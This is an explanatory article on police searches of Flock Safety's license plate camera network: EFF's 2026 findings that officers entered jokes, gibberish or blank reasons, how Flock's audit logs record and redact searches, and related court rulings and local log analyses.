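# Police searches of Flock's camera network with missing or bogus reasons

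## Flock's camera network and the reports of September 2026

Flock Safety is an American company that sells automated license plate readers (ALPRs), which are cameras with software that records the plate, appearance, time and place of each passing vehicle. Police officers across much of the United States can search these records in an online database, generally without a warrant. The search form has a field where the officer states the reason for the search. In September 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a nonprofit that campaigns for civil liberties in digital technology, published records of searches in which officers had entered jokes, insults or random letters in that field.

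Flock started in 2017. In an early paper, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) linked the company's growth partly to the security-camera industry's move to cloud services, which send footage to a vendor's servers instead of a recorder on the customer's premises. Flock had competition from the beginning. Motorola Solutions and Vigilant Solutions, which Motorola had bought, ran their own nationwide license plate database.

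### What the cameras record

A Flock camera is a small computer, usually beside a road. According to Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast*, it runs a modified version of Android, the phone operating system, and wirelessly sends what it captures to a database, where AI software catalogs it. Officers can therefore search without a plate number. Engadget gives the hypothetical query "green sedan with American flag bumper sticker", and an officer could also search using a witness's memory of only some scratches and a dirt bike in the truck bed.

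Each time a vehicle passes a camera, the network records a sighting with the place and time. A single sighting reveals little, but a plate's sightings in order of time show roughly where the car has been, with gaps where there are no cameras. Police can also use a list of wanted plates to watch for cars. Flock Safety's *Automated license plate readers and the Fourth Amendment*, a statement of the company's legal views, describes alerts that go out when a camera picks up a listed plate. A search instead looks through past sightings. It works only because the cameras record everybody, including drivers whom nobody suspected of anything when they drove by. The stated reasons that EFF published were for searches of this kind.

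The software also makes mistakes. Police pulled over several Colorado drivers, Engadget reports, after cameras confused the digit zero with the letter O.

### Scale and retention

Flock says it has about 120,000 cameras nationwide, and its system scans about 20 billion plates a month, according to TechSpot's *Flock is finally requiring police to have a real reason* (September 24, 2026). That is about 5,500 plates per camera per day. The monthly figure counts every scan, so a commuter who passes the same camera twice each workday adds about 40 a month. Law Street Media's *Federal Courts Emerge as New Battleground* reports that the cameras are in more than 5,000 cities and towns, but this count is less certain because it comes from an advocacy group.

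*Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* (Tokson, 2026) notes that more than 80 cities have canceled ALPR contracts or declined to renew them, though Flock says that its new contracts far outnumber its cancellations. Police departments value the cameras for finding missing children, stolen vehicles and hit-and-run drivers. It is less clear whether the cameras also reduce crime. Defenders cite studies suggesting that they can cut car thefts, while Engadget says there is little evidence of any reduction in crime.

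How far back a search can go depends on how long each customer keeps its records. Flock has cut its default from 30 days to seven for new customers. Existing customers, whose cameras are already on the roads, have to opt in to the shorter period, so the change will take a while to have much effect. An agency that wants to keep data longer needs approval from an elected governing body or an elected official. TechSpot reports that, according to Flock, about 3% of its law-enforcement customers keep data for more than 30 days, and the maximum is one year.

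The default retention period affects how many sightings are open to search. At 20 billion scans a month, keeping them for 30 days across the network would leave about 20 billion sightings searchable at any moment, while keeping them for seven days would leave fewer than five billion. Either way, most would concern people of no interest to the police.

### One search, thousands of agencies

Flock's customers are cities, towns, neighborhoods and businesses, and each controls its own cameras. In Flock's records, a "network" means only the cameras of one customer. A police department can limit access to its cameras to its own area, but many join a nationwide arrangement that opens their sightings to officers elsewhere. A nationwide search covers the cameras of every agency that has opted to share its data across the country. The ACLU of Massachusetts pointed out that police as far away as Texas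 can search footage from Massachusetts.

A single search can cover tens of thousands of cameras. Alajaji and Maass (2026) open *The High Crime of “LMAO”*, the EFF post that set off the September coverage, with a search by a Goshen Police Department officer on May 7, 2025. It covered 6,474 networks with a total of 82,413 cameras, more than two thirds of the number Flock has today. The average of about 13 cameras per network suggests that the system's breadth comes more from many small customers than from a few large ones. Koebler (2026), in *Cops Search Thousands of Flock Cameras for Reasons of ‘LMAO’*, describes a smaller search from the summer of 2025 by an officer of the sheriff's department in Lake County, Indiana, which covered a little over 19,000 cameras in 1,558 cities and towns.

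An agency that joins the nationwide sharing arrangement in effect gives other agencies standing permission to search its cameras. It does not approve each search, and the searching officer may work under quite different laws. In May 2025, authorities in Texas searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who they said had self-administered an abortion. The search included cameras in Washington and Illinois, where abortion is legal (Sanders, 2026, *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split*). The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that the search was for her safety.

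Flock has no direct contract with federal law enforcement, according to Engadget, but Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and other federal agencies often get access through local police. In Denver, the ACLU of Colorado obtained logs showing that local police had run more than 1,400 searches on ICE's behalf. Stanley (2025), in *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police*, objects more broadly to a private company holding a national record of people's movements in which police can look up any vehicle they notice.

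### Searching without a warrant

TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* notes that police need a warrant for a person's cell phone location history but not for Flock's database. To get a warrant, an officer has to set out facts that justify the search, and a judge decides whether to allow it. For a Flock search, the officer fills in a form. The stated reason is therefore one of the few checks made at the time of a search, and it is a weak one, because no judge reads it first and, as Koebler reports, some officers left the box blank and searched anyway.

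Courts have not settled whether the Constitution allows this. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but in January 2026 a federal court in Virginia held that Norfolk's camera program was not a "search". The plaintiffs have appealed, and Parsi's *ALPRs and the Fourth Amendment* disputes the ruling. In October a federal judge in Oklahoma, Sara E. Hill, threw out evidence from a warrantless Flock search, and in November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, declined to follow her ruling.

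Hill and Lewis disagree mainly about which facts matter. Hill considered the results of a search in which a sheriff's deputy looked up a car for no apparent reason except its California plate. The deputy received a month of location data, with more than fifty sightings in several states. Flock's default retention period was also a month; under the new default, the same search would have gone back a week. Lewis focused on how the system collects data, reasoning that a car leaves a trace only when it passes a camera and that each trace is only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time". He relied on an earlier ruling that people driving on public roads have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements. Flock Safety makes a similar argument based on *United States v. Knotts*, a 1983 Supreme Court decision.

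Both descriptions fit Flock's network, because each sighting is a snapshot and one search can return all the snapshots together. The legal question is whether the collection reveals something that no single sighting does. On that question, a newer Supreme Court decision may matter more than *Knotts*. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Court limited the government's access to Google's location records. EFF and the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, think the ruling could affect license plate readers too, according to the Washington Examiner's *Flock off*, an opinion piece hostile to the company. A Flock spokesman said that Hill's ruling went against the weight of authority and that the company expected a higher court to overturn it.

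None of this had come up yet when the officers in EFF's records ran their searches, from 2023 onward. The practice then was to ask officers for a reason and let them decide what to write.

### The September reports

EFF published the analysis on the morning of September 14, 2026. About half an hour later 404 Media, a technology news site, ran Koebler's story on it, which was possible because EFF had shared the analysis with the site. The analysis used Flock's own records, which include an entry for every search. The public can obtain these entries from government agencies through records requests. Koebler dates the searches from 2023 to late 2025, when Flock replaced the free-text box with a list of set reasons.

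The story describes two groups that later headlines tended to treat as one. Dozens of officers typed jokes, abuse or gibberish. "Thousands upon thousands", in Koebler's words, wrote something uninformative such as "investigation" or "test", or wrote nothing. Alajaji and Maass say that police "routinely" search the database without a legitimate justification, and the word fits the second group much better than the first. The uninformative and blank entries are also better evidence of ordinary practice than the jokes that made the news.

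Koebler also related the entries to 404 Media's earlier work with similar logs, which had exposed searches on behalf of ICE and the Texas abortion case. EFF had asked the departments about particular entries. Some replied that they had counseled the officers concerned, which at least confirms that those entries were real and not data errors.

TechSpot followed on September 15, crediting the records to EFF. It reported that the throwaway reasons continued into 2026, after the change to preset reasons, whereas Koebler's account stops in late 2025. *Flock Searches for the LOLs* (Hongo, 2026) introduced the September 16 newsletter in which EFF promoted its findings. The car site Jalopnik published *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock* (Tsui, 2026) on September 17. The next day, the site Futurism published *Cops Are Giving Complete Nonsense Reasons to Search Thousands of Flock Cameras* (Landymore,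 2026), which credited both EFF and 404 Media. TechSpot and Futurism were both retelling EFF's analysis, so their agreement adds no weight to it. Requesting the logs would be a better way to check the findings.

TechRadar, a consumer technology site, published its version on September 17, about 40 minutes after Jalopnik. The headline of Collins (2026) began with the quotation *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'*, followed by an accusation that American police were ignoring oversight of the cameras and searching a nationwide network "with bogus reasoning". Koebler had printed the quoted entry three days earlier, among the results of EFF's analysis, and 404 Media had put "leave me alone" in the summary under its own headline.

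TechRadar's headline also left out the first word of the entry, which reads in full "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone". The officer named a crime but not a case number, and the omission makes it appear that the officer gave no reason at all. The entry neither proves that there was a robbery nor shows that the robbery was bogus.

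## What Flock records about each search, and who can see it

EFF analyzed entries from Flock's audit log, which records who searched, when, how widely and for what stated reason. An entry is good evidence that a search took place, but the log has no column for what the search found or what the officer did with the result.

### From the form to the log

The officer starts by choosing a tool. Have I Been Flocked?, a website run by Flock critic Cris van Pelt that collects logs released by police, explains the main ones in *Search Types*. The "search" tool finds vehicles by plate, color, make or body type on cameras that the officer's agency can access directly, over any period the officer sets. The "lookup" tool takes a plate and shows where cameras across a state or the country have seen it in the past 1, 7, 14 or 30 days. If a camera's owner does not share directly with the officer's agency,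 a lookup may show the location without the picture. Other tools find vehicles that resemble an uploaded image, or cars that often travel near a given car.

How far a search reaches depends on other agencies' sharing settings. Garrett Langley, Flock's founder and chief executive, described the options in the company's *Setting the Record Straight* (2025). An agency can share with one other department, with every agency within a set distance, or with its whole state. It can also join National Lookup, a nationwide arrangement that accepts only complete plate numbers. Flock has turned off National Lookup in states that forbid sharing across state lines, such as California.

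The officer then enters a reason and sometimes a case number. The system returns the matching sightings and saves a record of the search. According to Langley, the record goes into the audit trail of every agency whose cameras were searched, so a nationwide search leaves thousands of copies.

### What each column can prove

*Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (Van Pelt, 2025) reproduces the 13-column header of a released log. The table lists the columns beside what EFF reports about the Goshen officer's search.

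| Column | What it holds | What it can show | The Goshen search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | User account | Whose login ran the search | Not given |
| Org Name | Agency of that account | Which agency should answer for the search | Goshen Police Department |
| Total Networks Searched | Number of customers' networks | How widely the search reached | 6,474 |
| Total Devices Searched | Number of cameras | The same, in cameras | 82,413 |
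| Time Frame | Start and end of the period searched | How far back the officer looked | Not given |
| License Plate | Plate entered | Which car, and whether officers kept searching for it | Not given |
| Reason | Text the officer typed | What the officer wrote, true or not | "idk" |
| Case # | File number | Where to look for the investigation, if the number is real | Not given |
| Filters | Color, make and similar details | What kind of vehicle the officer wanted | Not given |
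| Search Time | Date and time of the search | When it happened, and perhaps whether the officer was on duty | May 7, 2025; hour not given |
| Search Type | Tool used | Whether it was a lookup, for example | Not given |
| Text Prompt | Description in ordinary words | What the officer asked the software to find | Not given |
| Moderation | Usually the word "allow" | Apparently, whether Flock's filter let the search through | Not given |

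The name and organization columns identify the account used for a search, not necessarily the person who ran it. In *The Platform*, Van Pelt found that Flock employees had accounts at the police department in Dunwoody, Georgia. One of them, a vice president, ran more than 400 searches in 2025, including "unicycle" and "rocket car". In other departments' logs, the employees' searches appeared to come from Dunwoody police.

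The logs can also lack a search one would expect to find in them. Van Pelt compared the logs with an affidavit in which an FBI task force officer in Houston swore to having searched two plates after a robbery in November 2025. The logs for that month had 81 searches for one plate and 86 for the other, but none from the account that seemed to be the officer's. The officer may have used a colleague's login or accessed the system in a way that leaves no ordinary record. Van Pelt's collection of logs may also be incomplete.

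The network and camera counts have problems too. Van Pelt's *The 250,000+ Camera "City-Wide" Network* prints in full a row from October 31, 2025, that records a lookup by a drug task force in Brookfield, Missouri. The lookup covered six hours of sightings, with the reason "ICE detainer" and the case number 643. The row lists 25,263 networks, about four times the usual number for a nationwide search, and 257,806 cameras. In the moderation column, instead of the usual "allow", somebody had written that a bug had started the search on more cameras than the officer intended, and that no data from them "was accessed or viewed".

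If the note is right, the counts can include cameras that returned nothing to the officer. The note also means that somebody at Flock could add to a row after the search, although the company calls the log tamper-proof. Van Pelt adds that the log leaves out searches that Flock's filter blocks, so an officer who tries a forbidden reason and then a permitted one would leave a record of only the second.

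Camera counts in older rows may be unreliable. In two of van Pelt's 2024 samples, from Shelby Township, Michigan, and Houston, the number of cameras exactly equals the number of networks (4,341 and 5,888), which is hard to believe for searches that large. According to Have I Been Flocked?, the camera column also disappeared between November 2024 and February 2025.

Some text prompts describe people rather than vehicles. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* found prompts such as "person on skateboard". A prompt can reveal more about a search than the stated reason does, but the prompt column is empty for an ordinary plate lookup.

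### The Goshen search

The published details of the Goshen search are the agency, the date, two counts and the reason entered, "idk." Van Pelt says a nationwide search usually reaches about 6,400 networks, so this was almost certainly one. If it went through National Lookup, the officer must have entered a complete plate number, because Langley says the tool accepts nothing else. In that case, the officer was looking for a particular car rather than browsing passing traffic, despite entering "idk."

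A search for a particular plate may still be improper, because people who misuse the system to follow somebody they know also enter a particular plate. The case number would be the most useful evidence of the search's purpose. A genuine number from a case opened before the search would make "idk" look like carelessness, but if the field were empty, nothing in the row would justify the search. The plate is unlikely to come from EFF. Cara Gagliano, one of its attorneys, told 404 Media that EFF does not release data about the people whom police have searched for.

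The Goshen department's own log should hold the officer's name, the plate and any case number. Every agency the search reached should also have a copy of that log entry. There could be somewhat fewer than 6,474 of these agencies, since some customers seem to have separate networks for different products.

### Whether officers had to give a reason

TechSpot calls the reason field "mandatory", and Langley wrote in June 2025 that a reason was "required, every time", whether officers searched their own agency's cameras or shared ones. But Josh Thomas, Flock's chief communications officer, later announced in *Offense Type Dropdown* (2025) that officers would have to pick an offense from a list, and that the old reason field would become optional unless they picked "Other". He wrote that agencies "still have the option to require it". The word "still" suggests that agencies had been choosing whether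 to require a reason before the change.

In its analysis of searches that used stereotypes about Romani people, EFF wrote that the system prompts police for "a reason and/or case number", which is looser than requiring a reason. The blank reasons that Koebler reported fit that description, but they do not quite show that Langley was wrong, because the records go back to 2023, when the form may have worked differently. Some officers may also have entered a case number instead.

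Departments mixed up the reason and case number boxes. In February 2024, the San Diego Police Department's *Flock Metadata Documentation & SPLA Notifications* (2024) ordered all members, effective immediately, to put a case or event number in the "Reason" field so that auditors could confirm that each search was proper. The form probably didn't already require a number, or the department would not have needed the order. In van Pelt's samples, the Shelby Township officer typed "COM-13-24" as the reason and left the case number blank. A user at the US Postal Inspection Service entered the same seven digits in both boxes. The Houston officer wrote "INV" as the reason and gave no case number.

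Flock's staff were not consistent either. Van Pelt, in *Flock vs. FOIA*, quotes a February 2025 email in which a Flock employee told police in Ridgecrest, California, that a case number or call number was a "Flock Requirement" and that FBI security policy also required one. The FBI passage in the email only requires users to give a reason when certain officials ask for it, and does not mention case numbers.

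Eight months earlier, another Flock employee had sent the same department a form email with different advice. It suggested that the department might want to hide its public search log if officers were not consistently searching with case numbers. At least some of Flock's staff therefore knew that officers could search without a case number.

Flock's stated rules appear to have required a reason for each search by mid-2025, and the software at many agencies probably did too, but the software apparently did not enforce this everywhere in the years EFF studied. Where officers had to fill in the reason field, it accepted almost any text. Flock began blocking some forbidden terms in searches of Illinois cameras in June 2025, but officers soon found that "investigation" or even "hehehe" would get through, according to the ACLU.

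### Case numbers and case files

A stronger check would compare the case number with the police department's own files and refuse the search if no such case existed. Flock's documents don't describe such a check. Langley calls the case number box a free text field, and van Pelt found a released log where someone had filled that box with an entire police report on a fatal hit-and-run, including the defendant's date of birth. Software that matched case numbers to files, or even limited the length of entries, would have rejected it.

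The ACLU points out that an officer can invent a case number or enter the wrong one. It cites civil rights lawyers who say that some officers file body camera footage under incorrect numbers so that nobody will find it. The Record reports that Flock will require case numbers except in emergencies, but officers will still be able to enter false ones.

An outsider can learn little from even a genuine case number, because each department assigns its own and, as the ACLU notes, nobody could realistically request the case file for every search in a log. The department that ran the search can check the number much more easily, since it has both the log and the files. A supervisor there could compare the two, but Flock's form doesn't do this check.

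### Two audits of the same search

Flock records the rows in two kinds of log, according to Have I Been Flocked?'s *How to Request Audit Logs*. An organization audit lists searches by an agency's own users. A network audit lists searches that covered the agency's cameras, including those by other agencies. The Goshen search should appear in Goshen's organization audit and in the network audits of the agencies whose cameras it covered. Administrators can download either log as a spreadsheet, 31 days at a time.

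A police chief needs the organization audit to check how the department's own officers use the system, while a city council needs the network audit to see what outsiders do with the city's cameras. In July 2025, for example, police in Berkeley, California, found that outside agencies had searched the city's data with the terms "ICE" and "CBP" (Customs and Border Protection). The agencies used Flock's statewide lookup tool, according to City of Berkeley (2026).

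About 75% of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU, so most network audits list searches from across the country, far more than a small department could review. A department that notices a bad entry has no authority over the officer who made it, but it can complain to the officer's employer or stop sharing its cameras.

Some agencies publish a third, much less detailed log on a web page that Flock calls a transparency portal. Each agency decides what goes into it. Thomas (2025) announced in *Policy Pulse* on October 30 that agencies could now include the reason, the case number, both or neither. Until then, the log had always included the reason. Flock said it made the change because officers sometimes typed sensitive details of active investigations into the reason field. In the 2024 form email, Flock staff assured police that there was "nothing the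 public can gain from this report", because it gave only the date, camera and reason.

### How the logs reach the public

People get the fuller logs by filing public records requests with the police department or city, not with Flock. In response to a narrow request in MuckRock's *FOIA Request*, the Grand Traverse County sheriff's office released three pages showing a single deputy's use of Flock since July 2023. 404 Media obtained a much larger file, with more than 700,000 searches by hundreds of agencies, all from June 2025.

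Because so many agencies hold copies of a search record, someone refused by one agency may be able to get it from another. WDRB's *Flock alters system tracking transparency while shadow of alleged misuse cases expands* reports that Bob Sklar, a critic of the local government in North Manchester, Indiana, asked who had placed an alert on his car. The town confirmed the alert but would not name the officer, and the sheriff's office claimed that state law exempted all its Flock data.

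Sklar then entered his plate on van Pelt's site and found 63 searches by the town's police and the county sheriff's office, from December 2024 through the end of 2025. Reporters confirmed dozens of them using logs from police departments in other states. Sklar could not find out about the searches from the agencies that ran them. The agencies said the searches were legitimate, but the logs don't show whether they were.

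An agency can release a log but withhold much of its contents. In a September 2025 guide for customers, Flock suggested that they consider redacting plates, search reasons and case numbers, negotiate a shorter period, and ask whether they could charge a fee in advance. Van Pelt objects that records laws generally allow redactions only on grounds set by statute, not whenever an agency considers a field sensitive.

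Some contracts also give Flock a role in records requests. Johnston, Iowa, must notify the company when someone requests information that the contract marks as confidential, and give it at least ten days to go to court. Lawyers for Prosser, Washington, considered refusing one request on the theory that an audit log does not exist as a record until somebody generates it. One wrote to the other, "i think we're on thin ice". Prosser turned its cameras off two months later.

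### The December 2025 redactions

Until December 2025, a network audit included the searching officer's name, the plate and the vehicle details. Flock relied on each department to remove sensitive fields before releasing a log, and some did not. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reported that at least four departments had released logs with nothing redacted, exposing more than a million people, including suspects and crime victims. A log could show a plate next to a reason such as "homicide" or "drug trafficking".

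The sharing system made these mistakes much worse, because a department that releases its network audit also releases other agencies' searches. One clerk's mistake can expose investigations across the country. 404 Media had held some of the files for months without publishing them. Van Pelt built a site where anybody could enter a plate and see whether police had searched for it. By the time of 404 Media's report, the site covered more than 2.3 million plates by its own count.

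Flock responded by emailing its customers on December 8 and 9, 2025, to say that network audits would no longer include officers' names, the plates searched or the "vehicle fingerprint", Flock's term for details of a car's appearance. Van Pelt quotes one police department's notice that dates the change to December 11. WDRB puts it in the summer of 2026, but the emails and the notice are better evidence of when it began. The redactions also cover earlier searches. In van Pelt's samples, rows for searches from 2024 have "REDACTED" in the name, plate and filters columns.

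Accounts differ on what happened to the reasons officers had typed. The December 9 email, quoted in Van Pelt's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, also lists the "open text search reason" among the fields to be removed. But Thomas wrote the next day that network audits would include any reasons and case numbers along with the new offense type, and the December 11 notice does not list reasons among the information removed. WDRB reported that reasons were gone from network audits by the summer of 2026. Flock may have removed them later than the other fields, which would also explain WDRB's date.

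Flock says it made the change to protect officers and active investigations. A spokesperson told WDRB that activists had used released logs to identify undercover officers by name and published their contact information alongside details of investigations. Nearly 200 law enforcement leaders had raised the problem with the company. Flock added that the missing information is still available to the agency that ran the search.

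Critics accept that releasing plates was dangerous, but they object to the remedy. Flock could have masked the fields only in public copies, but as 404 Media points out, it withheld them from the police departments whose cameras other agencies were searching. Van Pelt says the program that redacts logs for his own site has fewer than 1,000 lines of code and can process millions of records in seconds. Flock told customers that redaction tools would come in 2026, and that until then they might consider switching from nationwide to statewide sharing.

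The critics have the better argument here. The leaks were a good reason to keep plates and undercover officers' names out of public releases, but a much weaker reason to hide an outside officer's name from the police chief whose cameras that officer had searched. The people police had searched for had as much to fear from the leaks as the police did. Withholding names is easier to justify if Flock could not trust departments to keep them private, and some had just shown that it couldn't. But Flock also tells cities that they own and control their data. The ACLU's model state bill would instead exempt plate numbers and identifying vehicle details from open-records laws, and it deals with audit logs separately.

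Flock also tried to get van Pelt's site taken down. A company acting for Flock complained to two of the site's web hosts, alleging that the site endangered officers and infringed intellectual property rights. One host, Cloudflare, refused because it found too little evidence of a violation. Langley wrote to the police chief of Staunton, Virginia, that activists were turning public records into a weapon against Flock and the police. The chief, Jim Williams, replied that residents asking questions about the cameras were "democracy in action". Staunton canceled its contract days later.

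The redactions affect some kinds of research more than others. Somebody counting entries like "idk" needs only the reason and the agency, but finding an officer who keeps looking up the same car requires the plate. Reporters could confirm the searches for Sklar's car from other states' logs only because those logs still included plates. To confirm a new search, they would need the organization audit of the agency that ran it, and in Sklar's case that agency had refused to release it.

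Flock Safety's *What Happens if a Law Enforcement Officer Misuses the Flock System?* (May 2026) still described "tamper-proof audit logs that record who searched what, when, and why". That fairly describes what an organization audit is supposed to contain, but a network audit no longer includes the "who" or most of the "what". To learn more about an outside search, a department has to contact the agency that ran it and quote the search's ID number, a field that Flock added or began to show around the time of the redactions.

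Those ID numbers may not be stable. In *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same*, Van Pelt compared eight downloads of the public portal log of West Des Moines, Iowa, from March and April 2026. Between one download and the next, 2.6% to 7.1% of the entries that should have stayed the same were replaced by an equal number of others. For example, two searches from the evening of March 4, both with the reason "invest", were replaced overnight by two with the same reason and network counts but different ID numbers and times. Van Pelt suspects that the portal draws on several copies of the database that do not always match. He has not confirmed that the ID numbers in network audits change in the same way.

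## What officers typed as their reasons

TechSpot reports that the logs in EFF's September 2026 analysis came from a single public records request. One request could have been enough to find searches from across the country, because each nationwide search is recorded in thousands of agencies' logs. Anyone who combines several agencies' logs has to remove these duplicates to avoid counting the same search many times.

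In 2025, EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches made by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. In May 2026, after analyzing "millions of searches", EFF argued that without a warrant requirement police were using the cameras for "virtually any whim". Press reports of the September findings contain fewer numbers. Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026) gives a count for one entry, "TBD", but no total for the searches EFF examined. The Goshen "idk" search of May 2025 could have come from the 12 million. EFF must have had other logs too, because some entries in the September findings are older than that collection and some are newer.

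The press reports don't describe how EFF picked out the entries either. A keyword search will find every "LMAO" but hardly any random strings of letters, because nearly every string is different. Finding those requires reading a list of all the distinct entries or writing software that flags text unlike any word. EFF's examples of keyboard mashing are therefore probably incomplete.

### Jokes after the drop-down list

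Throwaway reasons continued after Flock introduced its list of set reasons in late 2025, as TechSpot reported and contrary to Koebler's account. Carscoops' *Cops Used ‘LMAO,’ ‘Idk’ And Keyboard Gibberish To Justify License Plate Searches* (2026), citing EFF, reports that employees of the Barberton, Ohio, police department entered "LOL" or "lol" for a run of searches between March 2024 and May 2026. The late-2025 date may still fit most of the entries.

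Officers could still type jokes because Flock had kept the old text box, although it was now usually optional. In 2024 "LOL" was the whole stated reason, but in 2026 a Barberton employee could have typed it after choosing either "Other" or a specific offense, such as theft, which could have been true or false.

A drop in jokes after 2025 would be weak evidence that officers had become more careful, because many no longer had to type anything and Flock's redactions of network audits let outsiders see less of what officers did type. To learn what officers typed in 2026, researchers increasingly depend on each department to release the log of its own searches.

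### Five kinds of entry

The entries fall into five rough groups. Some could belong to more than one, and the numbers come from different sources, so they can't be added together.

| Kind of entry | Examples | What is known about how common it is |
|---|---|---|
| Blank or placeholder | No text, ".", "TBD" | More than 6,300 searches with "TBD", by more than 30 agencies |
| Vague word | "investigation", "inv", "test" | With blanks, "thousands upon thousands" of officers, according to Koebler |
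| Joke | "LMAO", "LOL", "Hehe", "Sexy" | With gibberish and other nonsense, dozens of officers |
| Keyboard mashing | "asdfg", "jhjhjkhj" | Agencies in at least six states |
| Insult or complaint | "idiot", "dickhead", "fuck this new search engine" | Individual examples only |

"TBD" has the most precise count, but its meaning is uncertain. It usually stands for "to be determined", which is a strange reason to give for a search the officer is about to run. If the log is as tamper-proof as Flock claims, the officer should not have been able to fill in the reason later. But RANGE Media (2025), a news outlet that examined Flock searches in Spokane County, Washington, points out that "TBD" could also mean "theft by deception", which is the name of an offense in states including Pennsylvania and Kentucky.

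The 6,300 searches average roughly 200 for each agency that ran them, in a system that thousands of agencies use. That suggests a habit in a few departments, where officers may be skipping the question or using a local abbreviation for fraud. EFF could help settle this by sorting the searches by state and checking which ones have case numbers. Until then, it would be a mistake to treat all 6,300 as searches without a reason.

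Police generally have to use the system for law enforcement, so an officer who types "investigation" has only repeated the condition for being allowed to search. "Test" may be true, since departments train new users and need to check that the software works. But a test on a real plate still brings up a real person's movements, and the word doesn't show whether the car belonged to the officer or to a stranger.

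Koebler's "thousands upon thousands" refers to officers, but the logs list searches. One officer who always types "investigation" can produce hundreds of entries, so far fewer officers may be involved than there are entries.

Among the jokes, police in Richmond, California, entered "Hehe", and an employee in Norton, Massachusetts, entered "Sexy", according to Carscoops. "Sexy" is more worrying because it could describe the driver, and an officer who looks up someone's movements because they are attractive is misusing the system. It could also describe the car or have nothing to do with either. A supervisor could start with the plate to find out who owned the car and whether the employee had looked it up before.

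Carscoops lists Georgia, Florida, Wisconsin, Ohio, Oklahoma and Kentucky as states where officers typed random letters as their reasons. Landymore reports that an Oklahoma officer entered "ghjhghjg" for a search of more than 83,000 cameras, about as many as the Goshen search covered. People don't usually type random letters in a box they can skip, so these entries suggest that the form, or at least the department, required some text.

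Some of the insults and complaints may not be nonsense. "Fuck this new search engine" is clearly about the software, and some departments blamed their officers' entries on frustration with it. "Idiot" could refer to the software, a colleague or a driver. "WEIRD KID" might describe somebody an officer had seen, as might "driving around being weird", which police in Thornton, Colorado, entered. Odd driving can be a sign of drunkenness or a medical emergency. The Thornton entry is thin, but unlike "investigation", it describes something an officer might have observed. A better objection is that police can look up a driver's movements over something so minor.

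### The "LMAO" search in Lake County

In July 2025, a sheriff's officer in Lake County, Indiana, searched 19,000 cameras and entered "LMAO" as the reason. Koebler's figure of 1,558 cities and towns probably comes from the log's count of networks. Businesses and neighborhoods can also have networks, so the number of cities and towns may be somewhat lower.

The officer who typed "LMAO" was looking for a particular license plate. The officer could, for example, have been conducting an ordinary investigation, demonstrating the system to a colleague, acting out of curiosity or trying to follow somebody. Tech Times UK notes that the entry does not establish why the officer searched, but its headline presents "LMAO" as the reason.

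As with the Goshen search, the plate and any case number would narrow the possibilities. Published accounts give neither, so they don't establish whether the search was proper or an abuse of the system.

### The robbery and the missing case number

The entry "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone", which Collins shortened for TechRadar's headline, gives an ordinary reason for police to look for a car. It does not belong with "LMAO" and "blah", although Koebler lists them together.

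The entry also suggests that the officer was expected to give a case number, since an officer would be unlikely to mention forgetting one unless the form, a supervisor or a department rule called for it. Some departments, such as San Diego's, did ask for case numbers. The software still ran this search without one.

A supervisor could still check this entry. The department could look for robberies around the date of the search, see which of them involved a vehicle and ask the officer which one the search was for. If there had been no robbery, the officer would have to explain the search. Neither "LMAO" nor "investigation" gives a supervisor a similar starting point, although "investigation" looks far more legitimate.

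The complaint drew attention to a missing case number, which is a common fault in Flock's logs. If the officer had typed only "robbery", the number would still have been missing, but probably nobody would have noticed. An analyst who counted this entry as nonsense and "robbery" as a proper reason would be distinguishing them mostly by tone.

### Spokane, Fall River and Wisconsin

Local logs give a better idea of what is normal. RANGE Media reviewed a network audit, with data analysis by the University of Washington's Center for Human Rights, of 2,301,239 searches that covered Spokane County's cameras between January 1 and June 23, 2025. The sheriff's network has a little over 60 cameras, and the searches averaged more than 13,000 a day. The sheriff's office ran 101,358 searches in the first half of the year, about 4% of the total. Nearly all the rest must have come from other agencies.

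RANGE Media found many entries like those in EFF's analysis, including ".", "1", "xxxx", "law" and "dice". It also found 15 searches, about one in 150,000 of those in the log, with some version of "bad guy" as the reason. Only one of the 15 had a case number. An officer in Mississippi ran 11 of them, with "NA" in the case number field.

Entries in the Spokane log are also easy for an outsider to misread. "Omg" presumably meant "outlaw motorcycle gang". RANGE Media found signs that "Operation Pimp Juice", which officers in Tennessee had entered without a case number, was a real operation against human trafficking involving ICE and Tennessee police, though the name sounds like a joke. A count of drug searches would also have to include the misspellings "drigs" and "drygs".

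Software may have produced some of the entries. RANGE Media lists "undefined" among the vague reasons, but JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages, often displays that word when a value is missing. The log also contains "pimp+juice" and "illegal+fish+possession+". Web addresses often use plus signs in place of spaces, so these reasons may have reached the log through a link or another program. An officer may have typed the words but probably didn't type the plus signs.

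Some of the strongest evidence of rule-breaking in the Spokane log comes from entries that are clear. The sheriff's office bans the use of its cameras for traffic enforcement, yet its own deputies entered "traffic infraction" twice and "TRAFFIC" twice. The sheriff's spokesman did not answer when RANGE Media asked whether such searches were allowed. There may be an explanation, such as a hit-and-run that a deputy described carelessly, but these reasons can at least be compared with the policy, whereas an entry like "LOL" would have given no sign of a possible violation.

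A search's outcome is weak evidence of whether the search was proper. Over two years, the county credited the cameras with 572 arrests, 247 recovered vehicles and 17 missing people found. RANGE Media counted each of these as a solved crime and calculated that the sheriff's office solved at most eight crimes per 1,000 searches, and probably closer to two. But a proper search may find nothing useful, since one investigation can take dozens of searches and many honest leads go nowhere.

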